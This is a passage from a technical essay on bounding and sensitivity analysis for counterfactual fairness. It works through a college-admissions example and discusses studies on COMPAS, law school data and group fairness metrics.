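Recorded traits can narrow the range even when there is no confounding to remove. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds than Tian and Pearl's by using such information. Suppose half the college's applicants in each group have a trait that predicts test results well and that group membership doesn't influence:

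| Applicants | Pass rate in group 0 | Pass rate in group 1 | Range for rejected members of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 90% | 70% | 67% to 100% |
| Without the trait | 30% | 10% | 22% to 33% |
| All, using the trait | 60% | 40% | 33% to 50% |

Of the 600 rejected members of group 1, 150 have the trait and 450 don't. Between 100 and 150 people in each set would have passed had they been in group 0, so the total is between 200 and 300. The upper bound on the share of all 600 who would have passed therefore falls from 100% to 50%. A rejected applicant with the trait could now meet the civil standard of proof, while the college could show that one without it probably would have failed anyway.

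The lower bound for all 600 stays at 1/3 because group 0 does better both among people with the trait and among people without it. The bound would rise only if group 0 did better in one of these sets and worse in the other, as happens with the teachers. A trait that group membership does influence, such as an earlier test score, can't be used this way without further assumptions, because people in the two groups who share a score may not be comparable.

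Dividing the data too finely creates a statistical problem. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026), which uses recorded traits to tighten bounds in this way, notes that the minimum and maximum functions in such formulas make estimation difficult. The paper has to handle the sharp corners these functions have where one term overtakes another.

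Suppose nobody's result depends on group and half of everyone passes. With only 25 people per group in each category, the observed pass rates will often differ by chance. The formula counts a chance advantage for group 0 as evidence of unfairness but sets an advantage for group 1 to zero, so the errors don't cancel. Averaged over many categories, the estimated lower bound would be about 6% instead of zero, and an auditor who ignored this could report unfairness that doesn't exist.

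### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Monotonicity, which here means that belonging to group 1 never helps anyone on the test, reduces the range to its lower end. If the court accepted this assumption, the claimant's probability would be 1/3, the lowest figure the data allow, even though she might want to argue for it. Her case would be stronger if some people did better in group 1, because more of the passes in group 0 would then have to come from people who would fail in group 1.

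*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) studies a slightly weaker assumption called comonotonicity. Under this assumption, if one person would do better than another in group 0, that person would not do worse than the other in group 1. For a pass-or-fail test, this means that changing group in one direction never turns a pass into a fail. The assumption doesn't specify which direction, but the two groups' pass rates show it. If the rates are equal, nobody's result depends on group.

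Kawakami and Tian think the assumption is plausible when two treatments differ only in intensity, such as a short and a long version of the same course. The opposite assumption gives the other end of the range, which they think is plausible when the treatments help different kinds of people, as with remedial teaching that mostly benefits weaker students. Race or sex could resemble either case, depending on how it affects schooling.

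A weaker assumption is that people who would pass in group 1 are at least as likely as others to pass in group 0. The applicant's probability then can't exceed 0.6, the overall pass rate in group 0, so her range becomes 1/3 to 0.6. This assumption rules out the reversed model but still doesn't settle her case under the civil standard. Analysts can also vary the strength of such an assumption with a sensitivity parameter.

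*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* treats experiments and assumptions alike as constraints on the calculation, and examines which would narrow a range the most for a given cost. In its example, survey data leave a range 0.6 wide for the share of people for whom a treatment makes the difference between success and failure. Running both possible experiments guarantees only that the width will fall to 0.4. A range narrower than that may come partly from assumptions rather than data.

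### Bounds designed for counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) adapts bounding to decisions that depend on several features. It assumes that the analyst knows the whole causal graph and that the error terms are independent. The difficulty is again that we don't know what value a feature like the test result would have had if the person had belonged to the other group.

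Their method replaces the unknown feature with its most and least favourable values. Suppose a program accepts 40% of group 0 files with a pass and 30% of those with a fail. A rejected member of group 1 would then have had a 30% to 40% chance of acceptance in group 0, whatever her test result there. The range is narrow when the decision depends only weakly on the feature. For the college, which accepts every applicant who passes and rejects every applicant who fails, the method gives a range of 0 to 1 and misses the lower bound of 1/3.

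Wu, Zhang and Wu tested the method on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew the true answer. They counted a decision as fair if changing group would change the chance of acceptance by no more than five percentage points. The table gives the change for each of four kinds of record, in percentage points:

| Record | Bounds | True change | Verdict from the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 to 39.9 | 32.8 | unfair |
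| 2 | 17.7 to 47.1 | 46.7 | unfair |
| 3 | −8.2 to 14.7 | −3.8 | undecided |
| 4 | 14.5 to 37.4 | 14.5 | unfair |

The bounds contain the true change every time and detect all three unfair cases. The decision for record 3 is fair within the five-point tolerance, but the bounds are too wide to show it.

They also show that a designer can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing a rule whose bounds both lie within the tolerance, which guarantees near-fairness under every model that satisfies the assumptions. On the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, such a rule classified 69.5% of people correctly, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary logistic regression and 66.9% for a rule that used only features unaffected by sex.

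In the simulated data, a rule based on an additive-noise model did much worse. For one kind of record, it rejected everyone as a member of one group but would have accepted them all as members of the other. The designer had assumed a single model, and it was wrong. But the guarantee for Adult requires independent error terms, which Fawkes and colleagues' check rules out for that dataset if sex is effectively random in the general population.

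Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, drop the assumption of independent error terms and allow hidden common causes. They still assume a known causal graph, but search every model consistent with it, so their bounds are as tight as the graph and data permit. The search is finite because a binary feature can respond to its binary causes in a finite number of ways. For the college's test there are four: always pass, always fail, pass only in group 0, and pass only in group 1. With three binary causes there are 256, so the calculation grows quickly with the number of causes.

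For the applicant, this method would give bounds of 1/3 to 1 if the analyst draws a graph that excludes a hidden common cause of group and test result, and 0 to 1 if the analyst draws one that allows it.

Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, calculate bounds without a graph, using only the causal order that the question implies. For example, asking whether changing someone's group could change their test result implies that group comes before test result. An analyst who knows little can therefore calculate valid bounds, but they are generally wider than bounds based on a graph. With only the college's records, the applicant's range would again be 0 to 1.

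### The COMPAS analysis

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim applied bounding to the COMPAS reoffending scores without assuming a finished causal graph. An algorithm first searched for graphs compatible with the data, and the researchers then removed arrows that contradicted background knowledge, such as an arrow from age to sex. This left one graph for each protected attribute.

They then drew thousands of causal models that fitted both the graph and the data, and calculated the effect of changing the attribute in each. The researchers prove that a finite number of values for each hidden factor is enough to represent every possible answer, even though hidden factors could take infinitely many. For race, with four yes-or-no variables, they needed 17 values for each hidden factor. They reported the interval that contained the middle 95% of the calculated effects.

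The intervals for people with a given record were wide. The table shows how much a change of age or sex would alter the chance of a high score, meaning one above 5 on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Defendants | Supposed change | Change in the chance of a high score, in points | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, more than two prior offences, misdemeanour | to over 30 | +3 to +37 | 34 |
| Under 30, more than two prior offences, felony | to over 30 | +1 to +25 | 24 |
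| Women, at most two prior offences, misdemeanour | to men | +8 to +47 | 39 |
| Women, at most two prior offences, felony | to men | −6 to +31 | 37 |
| Women, more than two prior offences, misdemeanour | to men | −36 to +7 | 42 |
| Women, more than two prior offences, felony | to men | −41 to −2 | 39 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, which suggests unfairness under the assumed graph, but none gives a useful estimate of its size. Surprisingly, defendants over 30 get high scores about 20 percentage points less often than younger ones. There is no interval for younger defendants with at most two prior offences because the sampling didn't produce a stable answer.

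For race, Rho and colleagues report a counterfactual effect of exactly zero and conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness. The effect has to be zero because their graph has no path from race to the score, whether direct or through the charge or prior offences. Under this graph, the whole gap in high scores between Black defendants and others, about 25 points, comes from hidden common causes. The interval for this spurious effect is 23 to 28 points, much narrower than those for individual records.

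The conclusion about race therefore depends on whether the graph is right to omit those arrows. Rho and colleagues give the example of a judge who treats the same conduct more strictly because of a defendant's race, which would create a path through the criminal record. They also acknowledge that another search algorithm could produce a different graph. They argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair when an algorithm produces the score, because that algorithm might infer information such as a defendant's postcode and use it against Black defendants.

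The 95% intervals also depend on the assumptions built into the sampling, which determine how often each model is drawn when the data can't distinguish between them. If the college's analyst gave equal weight to every probability between 1/3 and 1, the middle 95% would run from 35% to 98%. That interval would exclude both the aligned and the reversed models, although each fits the data perfectly. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case, which is safer for a claim about one person.

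### Bounds from counterfactual data

Raghavan and Bareinboim's theorem shows that no feasible experiment can identify the applicant's probability, but *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* also derives tighter bounds on quantities of this kind. These bounds assume very little about the graph. Group may affect the test result, and the two may have hidden common causes. Let $r$ be the share of actual members of group 1 who would have passed in group 0. The bounds are then

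$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r - p_1}{1 - p_1}\right\} \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left\{1,\ \frac{r}{1 - p_1}\right\}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $r$ in place of $p_0$, and $r$ equals $p_0$ if there is no confounding. If better schools in one district explain part of the gap, so that only 50% of group 1 would have passed in group 0, the applicant's range is 1/6 to 5/6. An analyst who used group 0's own pass rate of 60% would wrongly exclude values between 1/6 and 1/3.

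With two groups, a survey and an ideal experiment already determine $r$, so the new bounds are no tighter than those from Tian and Pearl's method using the same data. They can be tighter with three or more groups. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and an experiment finds that 60% of all people would pass if they were in group 0. If 60% of the actual members of group 0 pass, the other two groups must also average 60%. But the rate for group 1 alone could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, which leaves the applicant's range at 0 to 1. If researchers could measure that rate directly and found it to be 60%, her range would shrink to 1/3 to 1.

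Measuring it would require counterfactual randomisation, which works for the car colours in traffic footage but not for a lifetime of schooling. In simulations with three car colours, Raghavan and Bareinboim found that data from this kind of randomisation narrowed the range considerably.

*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves sharp bounds for any number of groups and distinct outcomes, so better formulas won't further narrow the range from ordinary surveys and experiments. To get a range narrower than 1/3 to 1, the applicant would need recorded traits that help to predict her result, or an argument about how the same person's results in the two groups are related.

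## How sensitivity analysis shows what the verdict depends on

Bounds cover the worst failure of an assumption that the data permit, while sensitivity analysis recalculates the answer for failures of chosen sizes to find the size at which the conclusion changes. People can then discuss whether a failure that large is believable, which is often easier than deciding whether the assumption is exactly true.

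### From smoking to the college's test

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer, which Paul Rosenbaum later developed into an explicit statistical framework. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a sceptic suggests that smoking is harmless but a gene makes people both smoke and develop cancer. To explain the difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Doctors can judge whether such a gene is likely without finding it.

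The same reasoning applies to the college's 20-point gap in pass rates. Suppose 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 live in a district with better schools, but the college has no record of where people live. The analyst assumes a strength for the district's effect, works out how much of the gap it would explain, and recalculates the range for the rejected applicant:

| Assumed effect of the district on a pass rate in group 0 | Part of the gap it explains | Chance that the applicant would have passed in group 0 |
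|---|---|---|
| none | 0 points | 33% to 100% |
| 20 points | 6 points | 23% to 90% |
| 40 points | 12 points | 13% to 80% |
| 67 points | 20 points | 0% to 67% |

To explain the whole gap, the district would have to raise the pass rate from about 13% to 80%. If an expert on schools says that no district raises it that much, the finding that the college's rule is unfair to some members of group 1 still holds. But the applicant's range contains one half in every row, because we can't learn from the district's effect how her two potential results are related.

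Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish sensitivity analysis from fitting a model with a hidden variable. The data cannot determine how strong the hidden cause is, so the analyst holds its strength fixed instead of estimating it. The rest of the model can then be estimated, and the analyst never has to say how probable each strength is.

### Scoring a fair predictor under a different model

Kilbertus and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original definition, Kusner and Silva, applied this logic to counterfactual fairness. They returned to the law school data, with race as the protected attribute. Their guessed model, Model A, has race affecting both earlier grades $G$ and entrance scores $L$, and grades affecting scores:

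$$G = f_G(A) + \epsilon_G, \qquad L = f_L(A, G) + \epsilon_L.$$

Model A treats the two error terms as independent. Model B has the same equations but gives the error terms a correlation $p$, which could arise if, say, family wealth raised both grades and scores. The analyst chooses $p_{\max}$, the largest correlation to consider, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Fit Model A and subtract each student's predicted grade and score from the actual ones to get the two error terms. Train a predictor of first-year grades on the error terms alone. If Model A is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
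2. Fit Model B with $p$ held at a chosen value, and calculate each student's error terms again.
3. Use Model B to work out the grade and score each student would have had as a member of the other racial group. For the purposes of the test, these count as the truth.
4. Give the counterfactual record to the predictor, which still uses Model A's equations to extract error terms from it.
5. Square the difference between the predictions for the actual record, $\hat{y}_i$, and the counterfactual record, $\hat{y}_i'$, and average over all $n$ students.

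They call the result counterfactual unfairness, or CFU:

$$\text{CFU} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_i'\right)^2.$$

If Model A is right, the two predictions are identical and the score is zero. An analyst can also work backwards by choosing an unacceptable score, finding the smallest correlation that produces it, and asking experts whether that much confounding is plausible.

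With two features, the worst score within a budget occurs at $p_{\max}$, so the analyst only has to repeat the calculation over a grid of values. With more features, a grid soon becomes impractical, because ten features have 45 pairs and trying ten values for each would take $10^{45}$ fits. Setting every correlation to the maximum isn't always possible either. For example, if one error term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated. For these cases Kilbertus and colleagues wrote a second tool, which adjusts all the correlations together in small steps that raise the score. It may stop at a local peak, so the true worst case could be higher than the one it finds.

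On the law school data, they compared the predictor with two ordinary regressions, one that used every variable and one that left out race. The predictor's CFU rose quickly as the correlation $p$ moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations raised it less than positive ones. At every correlation, the predictor's CFU was lower than the unfairness of either regression.

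The second dataset came from a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. Kilbertus and colleagues combined answers on a five-point scale into measures of satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, and used them to predict overall health. Race was again the protected attribute. They allowed all three pairs of error terms to correlate and used the optimisation tool. The curve had a similar shape and again stayed below both baselines.

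### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison with the baselines uses two different measures of unfairness. CFU measures how much the predictor's output changes when a student's race changes. For the ordinary regressions, Kilbertus and colleagues measured the average squared distance between their predictions and those of the fair predictor, on the students' actual records. They reasoned that the distance from fair predictions is what matters in practice. But a rule that predicted the same grade for everyone would get a positive unfairness score on this measure, even though it would be counterfactually fair under any causal model. A better comparison would give the regressions the same counterfactual records from Model B and measure how much their predictions change.

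It is also doubtful whether the curves measure sensitivity to confounding at all. Model B lets a hidden cause link two features, but never lets it link a feature with group. To see why this matters, suppose Model B is

$$G = 70 - 10A + \epsilon_G, \qquad L = 0.2G - 3A + \epsilon_L,$$

and $\epsilon_L$ is on average 0.3 points higher for each extra point of $\epsilon_G$. An analyst who fits Model A would attribute this 0.3 to grades and find that $L$ rises by 0.5 points per point of $G$, with no direct effect of group. The two models disagree about why the groups' scores differ. But in both, moving a student from group 1 to group 0 raises her grade by 10 points and her score by 5 (in Model B, $0.2 \times 10 + 3$, and in Model A, $0.5 \times 10$). A predictor that is fair under Model A is therefore fair under Model B too.

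The same happens with any correlation if Model A's equations are flexible enough to absorb it, so the CFU should then be zero whatever the budget. The positive scores in the two studies may come from restrictions on the fitted equations, such as the penalty the researchers placed on large weights. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misspecification causes the initial jump in the law school curve and that numerical instability causes the rise at the end. Confounding between features would matter more if Model A had wrongly left out the arrow from race to entrance scores.

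### Varying how one person's two results are related

In step 3, each student keeps the same error terms in the other group, whatever the value of $p$, as in Kusner and colleagues' deterministic model. The analysis therefore varies the correlation between two features within one world, not the cross-world dependence of a single feature. If a college used only one test score, there would be no error terms to correlate, and the tool would report no unfairness at any budget.

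Suppose such a college standardises each score within the applicant's group, as in Silva's counterexample, and accepts everyone above $-0.5$. It accepts 69% of each group. A member of group 1 scores $-1$ and the college rejects her. If her two potential scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, her score in group 0 would have a mean of $-\rho$ and a variance of $1 - \rho^2$. The probability that she would have been accepted there is

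$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho - 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The table shows this probability for her and for two other rejected applicants:

| $\rho$ | Applicant at $-0.6$ | Applicant at $-1$ | Applicant at $-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

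The college's records are the same in every row. For the applicant at $-1$, the conclusion changes at $\rho = 0.5$. Below that value, the college would more likely than not have accepted her in the other group. For the applicant at $-0.6$, the conclusion changes at about 0.83 because she was close to the cut-off, and for the applicant at $-2$, it changes at 0.25. A single verdict on the rule would not show these differences between applicants.

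*Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* develops $\rho$ into a general sensitivity parameter. For someone with outcome $y$ under one condition, it predicts the outcome under the other as

$$\mu_1 + \rho\,\lambda\,(y - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average outcomes of similar people under the two conditions and $\lambda$ is the ratio of the spreads. Two common shortcuts turn out to be special cases. Analysts who add the average effect to a person's own outcome are assuming $\rho = 1$, at least when the spreads are equal. Those who use the average outcome of similar people in the other condition are assuming $\rho = 0$, and so discard what the person's own result might reveal. An analyst who never mentions cross-world dependence may still have chosen an extreme value for it.

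More data doesn't remove the error caused by using the wrong value of $\rho$. In simulations with a true $\rho$ of 0.5, the average squared error was 1.63 when the analyst used the correct value and 1.80 when the value was off by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. The average increase is modest, but for the applicant at $-1$, using 0.8 when the true value is 0.4 would lower her estimated chance from 54% to 31%.

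Even with the correct $\rho$, calculating her chance requires an assumption about the shape of the joint distribution. The table assumes it is normal. Suppose instead that three quarters of people would have the same standardised score in the other group and a quarter would have its negative. The correlation is still 0.5 and each group's scores are still normal, but her chance of acceptance in group 0 falls from 50% to 25%. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction* acknowledges that joint normality is as untestable as $\rho$.

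### Limiting how hidden factors combine

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) propose a different sensitivity parameter in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*. They object to models that reduce everything unobserved about a person to a single number, because cancer, for example, depends on genes, nutrition, lifestyle and much else.

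Suppose a test score depends on two hidden factors, preparation and calmness. On a chart with one factor on each axis, the combinations that give the same score form a contour line. A student's score shows which line she is on but not where on it. The factors might combine differently in the other group, which would produce different contour lines. Her possible scores in that group are those whose lines cross her original one.

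Melnychuk and colleagues prove that if the lines can bend freely, her expected score in the other group could be anywhere between the lowest and highest scores anyone gets there, however smooth the equations are. The high-scoring lines can bend around the one she is on without changing the overall distribution of scores. To rule out such cases, they limit how sharply the lines can bend, with $\kappa$ as the largest curvature allowed. Raising $\kappa$ widens the range.

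Setting $\kappa = 0$, its strictest value, makes all the lines straight but still doesn't give a unique answer. If someone scores $-1$ in a group with standard normal scores, the formula puts her expected score in the other group between about $-1.12$ and $1.12$. That range includes $-1$, where she keeps her rank, and $1$, where the ranks reverse, so we still can't tell whether a college with a cut-off of $-0.5$ would have accepted her.

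Melnychuk and colleagues interpret $\kappa$ as the degree of non-linearity between the outcome and those hidden factors whose effect depends on the treatment, which an expert would find hard to quantify. They say that exact bounds for a given $\kappa$ are intractable even for normal distributions, so they train neural networks to search for extreme cases and penalise curvature. The relation between the size of the penalty and $\kappa$ is unknown. In one of their two test datasets, some searches failed to bend the lines and produced bounds that were too narrow, an error that could cause an applicant to lose a case.

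Melnychuk and colleagues use their curvature model to vary the cross-world dependence, assuming there is no unmeasured confounding. Kilbertus and colleagues instead vary the unmeasured confounding and hold the cross-world dependence fixed. With De Lara's models, an analyst could vary the cross-world dependence on its own.

### Hidden causes of group membership

Kilbertus and colleagues considered hidden causes shared by two features, but not hidden causes that link group with features or decisions. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel allow for the second kind in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (2023). They put bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects into which Plečko and Bareinboim divide the gap between two groups. The sensitivity parameter, $\Gamma$, is 1 if there is no unmeasured confounding and increases as the confounding gets stronger.

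In the simplest version, with two groups, learning someone's hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds that they belong to group 1 by at most $\Gamma$, among people with the same recorded background. If half of these people belong to group 1 and $\Gamma$ is 2, learning someone's hidden factor could change their probability of belonging to group 1 from 1/2 to anything between 1/3 and 2/3.

For the college, a $\Gamma$ of 1.5 is enough to explain away the 20-point gap. Suppose a hidden trait completely determines whether someone would pass if they were in group 0, and 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have it. Then 40% of group 1 would have passed had they been in group 0, which is the same share that actually passed. Learning whether someone has the trait changes the odds that they belong to group 1 by a factor of 1.5.

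The district in the first table changes the odds by up to a factor of 2, but it explains the whole gap only if it raises pass rates by 67 points. $\Gamma$ doesn't limit how strongly the hidden factor affects results, so the bounds always reflect the worst-case effect. An expert who knows that districts have only moderate effects on test results can't express this through $\Gamma$, and may reject a finding of unfairness that the evidence supports.

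Schröder and colleagues rewrite each effect in terms of what would happen under one intervention at a time, bound the parts that confounding makes uncertain, and recombine the results. They then train a predictor to keep even the worst-case effects close to zero. In one simulation, the direct effect of the protected attribute was 6 to 14 percentage points for an ordinary predictor, 5 to 6 for one that ignored hidden causes, and 0 to 1 for theirs.

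This protection can greatly reduce accuracy. Schröder and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the same simulation, the ordinary predictor scored 0.82 and the robust one scored 0.76. With stronger confounding, the scores were 0.80 and 0.52, so the robust predictor did little better than guessing.

Schröder and colleagues also used real data, from a survey of American prisoners, to predict sentences for drug offences. The protected attribute is whether a prisoner is white, and race may affect the sentence indirectly through criminal history. They treated citizenship and the family's history of imprisonment as hidden causes and trained the robust predictor with $\Gamma = 2$. The ordinary predictor tended to give non-white offenders much longer sentences than white offenders, while the robust one gave the two groups sentences of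 similar length. They note that nobody can check this result, because the real causal effects are unknown.

The study doesn't show whether any one prisoner would have received the same sentence had they been of another race, because the effects are group averages, which are the same whatever the cross-world dependence. Schröder and colleagues say that their framework is for groups and that its standard differs from counterfactual fairness.

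### Fairness metrics for groups are fragile too

One might conclude that auditors should give up counterfactuals and compare groups directly. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined whether such comparisons are more secure. They trained three kinds of classifier on 14 standard datasets to satisfy various group metrics, and calculated how far each metric could be from its apparent value if the data had one of three common faults:

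- The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real one, as when a company uses performance reviews to measure the quality of its employees.
- Some people may be missing from the data, as when a bank knows only whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans.
- The organisation's other policies may influence the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers higher interest and so makes them more likely to default.

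All the datasets they reviewed had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three. For each fault, they chose a sensitivity parameter, such as the share of wrong outcomes or the share of missing people, and searched for the worst case consistent with the data.

Small faults in the data could make several metrics uninformative. On the Adult census data, Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier to satisfy equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in both groups. If 5% of the outcomes were wrong and 5% of the population were missing from the dataset, the difference in error rates could be as large as the metric allows.

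An example shows how errors in just 5% of recorded outcomes can affect a fairness metric so much. Suppose a third of the people in a dataset belong to group 1, and 10% of that group are recorded as having repaid a loan. If all the wrong outcomes are in group 1, they make up 15% of its records. Every recorded repayment in the group could then be a mistake, and the error rate among people who truly repaid could be almost anything. Demographic parity, which compares only acceptance rates and doesn't use the outcome, was the most robust metric. The metrics that measure how often a positive prediction is correct were among the most fragile.

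Group metrics therefore also need assumptions that the dataset can't confirm, but new data can help test them. A company can measure performance better, and a bank can lend to a random sample of the people it would normally reject and see who repays. No similar study would show what result an applicant would have had as a member of the other group.

Fawkes and colleagues also examined counterfactual fairness, which they measured as the share of people whose decision would change if their group were different. They assumed this share was known for the people in the dataset and varied only how many people were missing from it. Their analysis shows how much the missing people could change the share, but not how to find the share for those in the dataset.

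### How to choose a plausible value

A sensitivity parameter is useful only if someone can say which values are plausible. Schröder and colleagues suggest comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones. If the strongest recorded cause changes the odds of group membership by a factor of 1.2, a hidden cause that changes them by a factor of 1.5 would be considerably stronger than any recorded one. This is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on what the organisation chose to record. A college that collects only names and test results has no strong recorded cause to compare with, and it shouldn't benefit from having recorded so little.

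When there is no obvious value for $\Gamma$, Schröder and colleagues recommend raising it until the range includes zero and reporting the value at which that happens. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction* similarly recommends showing the results for a range of $\rho$. Reporting the threshold avoids treating one value as correct, but readers still have to judge whether a value such as 1.5 is large.

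*Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction* suggests judging $\rho$ by asking how much of the variation among similar people comes from hidden factors that would affect them in both conditions. If those factors account for a share $s$ of the variance in each condition and the rest is independent, $\rho$ equals $s$. Dawid's model splits the variance into components in the same way. (The formula printed in the paper leaves the shared variance out of the denominator, so it can give correlations above 1.) According to the paper, $\rho$ is often positive and sometimes fairly large in complex systems, but rarely close to 1.

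In support, the paper cites earlier findings that the correlation was positive in all of more than 30 real datasets and typically above 0.5. Calculating these correlations requires a substitute for each person's missing outcome. The Twins dataset, for which the paper reports a range of 0.5 to 0.7, uses the outcomes of two twins as the two potential outcomes of one baby. Twins are similar but still different people, and the correlation for a medical treatment may be a poor guide to the correlation for race or sex.

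Evidence from the college itself would be more relevant. Suppose it finds traits that group membership doesn't influence and that explain 80% of the variance in standardised scores in each group. Suppose also that these traits predict the same standardised score for a person in either group. The remaining 20% could be related in any way across the two worlds, so $\rho$ would lie between $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$. Given the normal shape, the applicant at $-1$ would then have at most a 45% chance of acceptance in group 0, so she would lose under the civil standard of proof. Traits that explained less than 75% of the variance would not settle her case in this way.

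Retests could set an upper limit on $\rho$. If the same people's scores on two days have a correlation of 0.9, and we assume that the applicant's luck on the day would have been different in the other group, $\rho$ can't be above 0.9. Her chance would then be at least 18%. But if we hold fixed her luck and everything else that doesn't depend on group, the retest sets no upper limit. Data can't show which assumption is right, because each defines a different question about her.

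Added assumptions can also make a result look more secure than it is. Fawkes and colleagues give an example from the COMPAS reoffending data, where police records miss some people who reoffend. Removing one arrow from the causal graph adds the assumption that a person's chance of being recorded depends only on their group and whether they reoffended. One of the error rates then stays the same, however many reoffenders the records miss. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, so that readers can see which assumption produces the result.

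### Who should choose it

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) presents the tools as a way for decision-makers to measure how unfair their own classifier becomes if their assumptions don't hold. This makes sense while an organisation is designing a rule. But in a dispute, the college benefits from a value of $\rho$ near 1 and the rejected applicant benefits from a low one, so neither should set it alone.

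The choice also combines a factual judgement with a judgement about what is acceptable. Teachers and education researchers may have evidence on the factual questions, such as how strongly a district affects test results or whether the two groups' schools reward different abilities. A court, a regulator or whoever else is accountable for the rule should decide how large a chance of a changed decision is acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues leave both the plausible amount of confounding and the unacceptable level of unfairness to experts in the field. Knowledge of schools qualifies those experts to judge the confounding, but gives them no special authority to decide how much unfairness is acceptable.

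It would help if the parties agreed on a range for $\rho$ before anyone calculated what it implied for the case. Suppose they settle on 0.6 to 0.9 and accept the normal shape. The chance that the applicant at $-1$ would have been accepted in group 0 is then between 18% and 45%, so she loses for every value in that range. If they can agree only on 0.4 to 0.9, the chance is between 18% and 54%, and the court would have to decide whether $\rho$ is below 0.5, using whatever reasons experts on schools can give.
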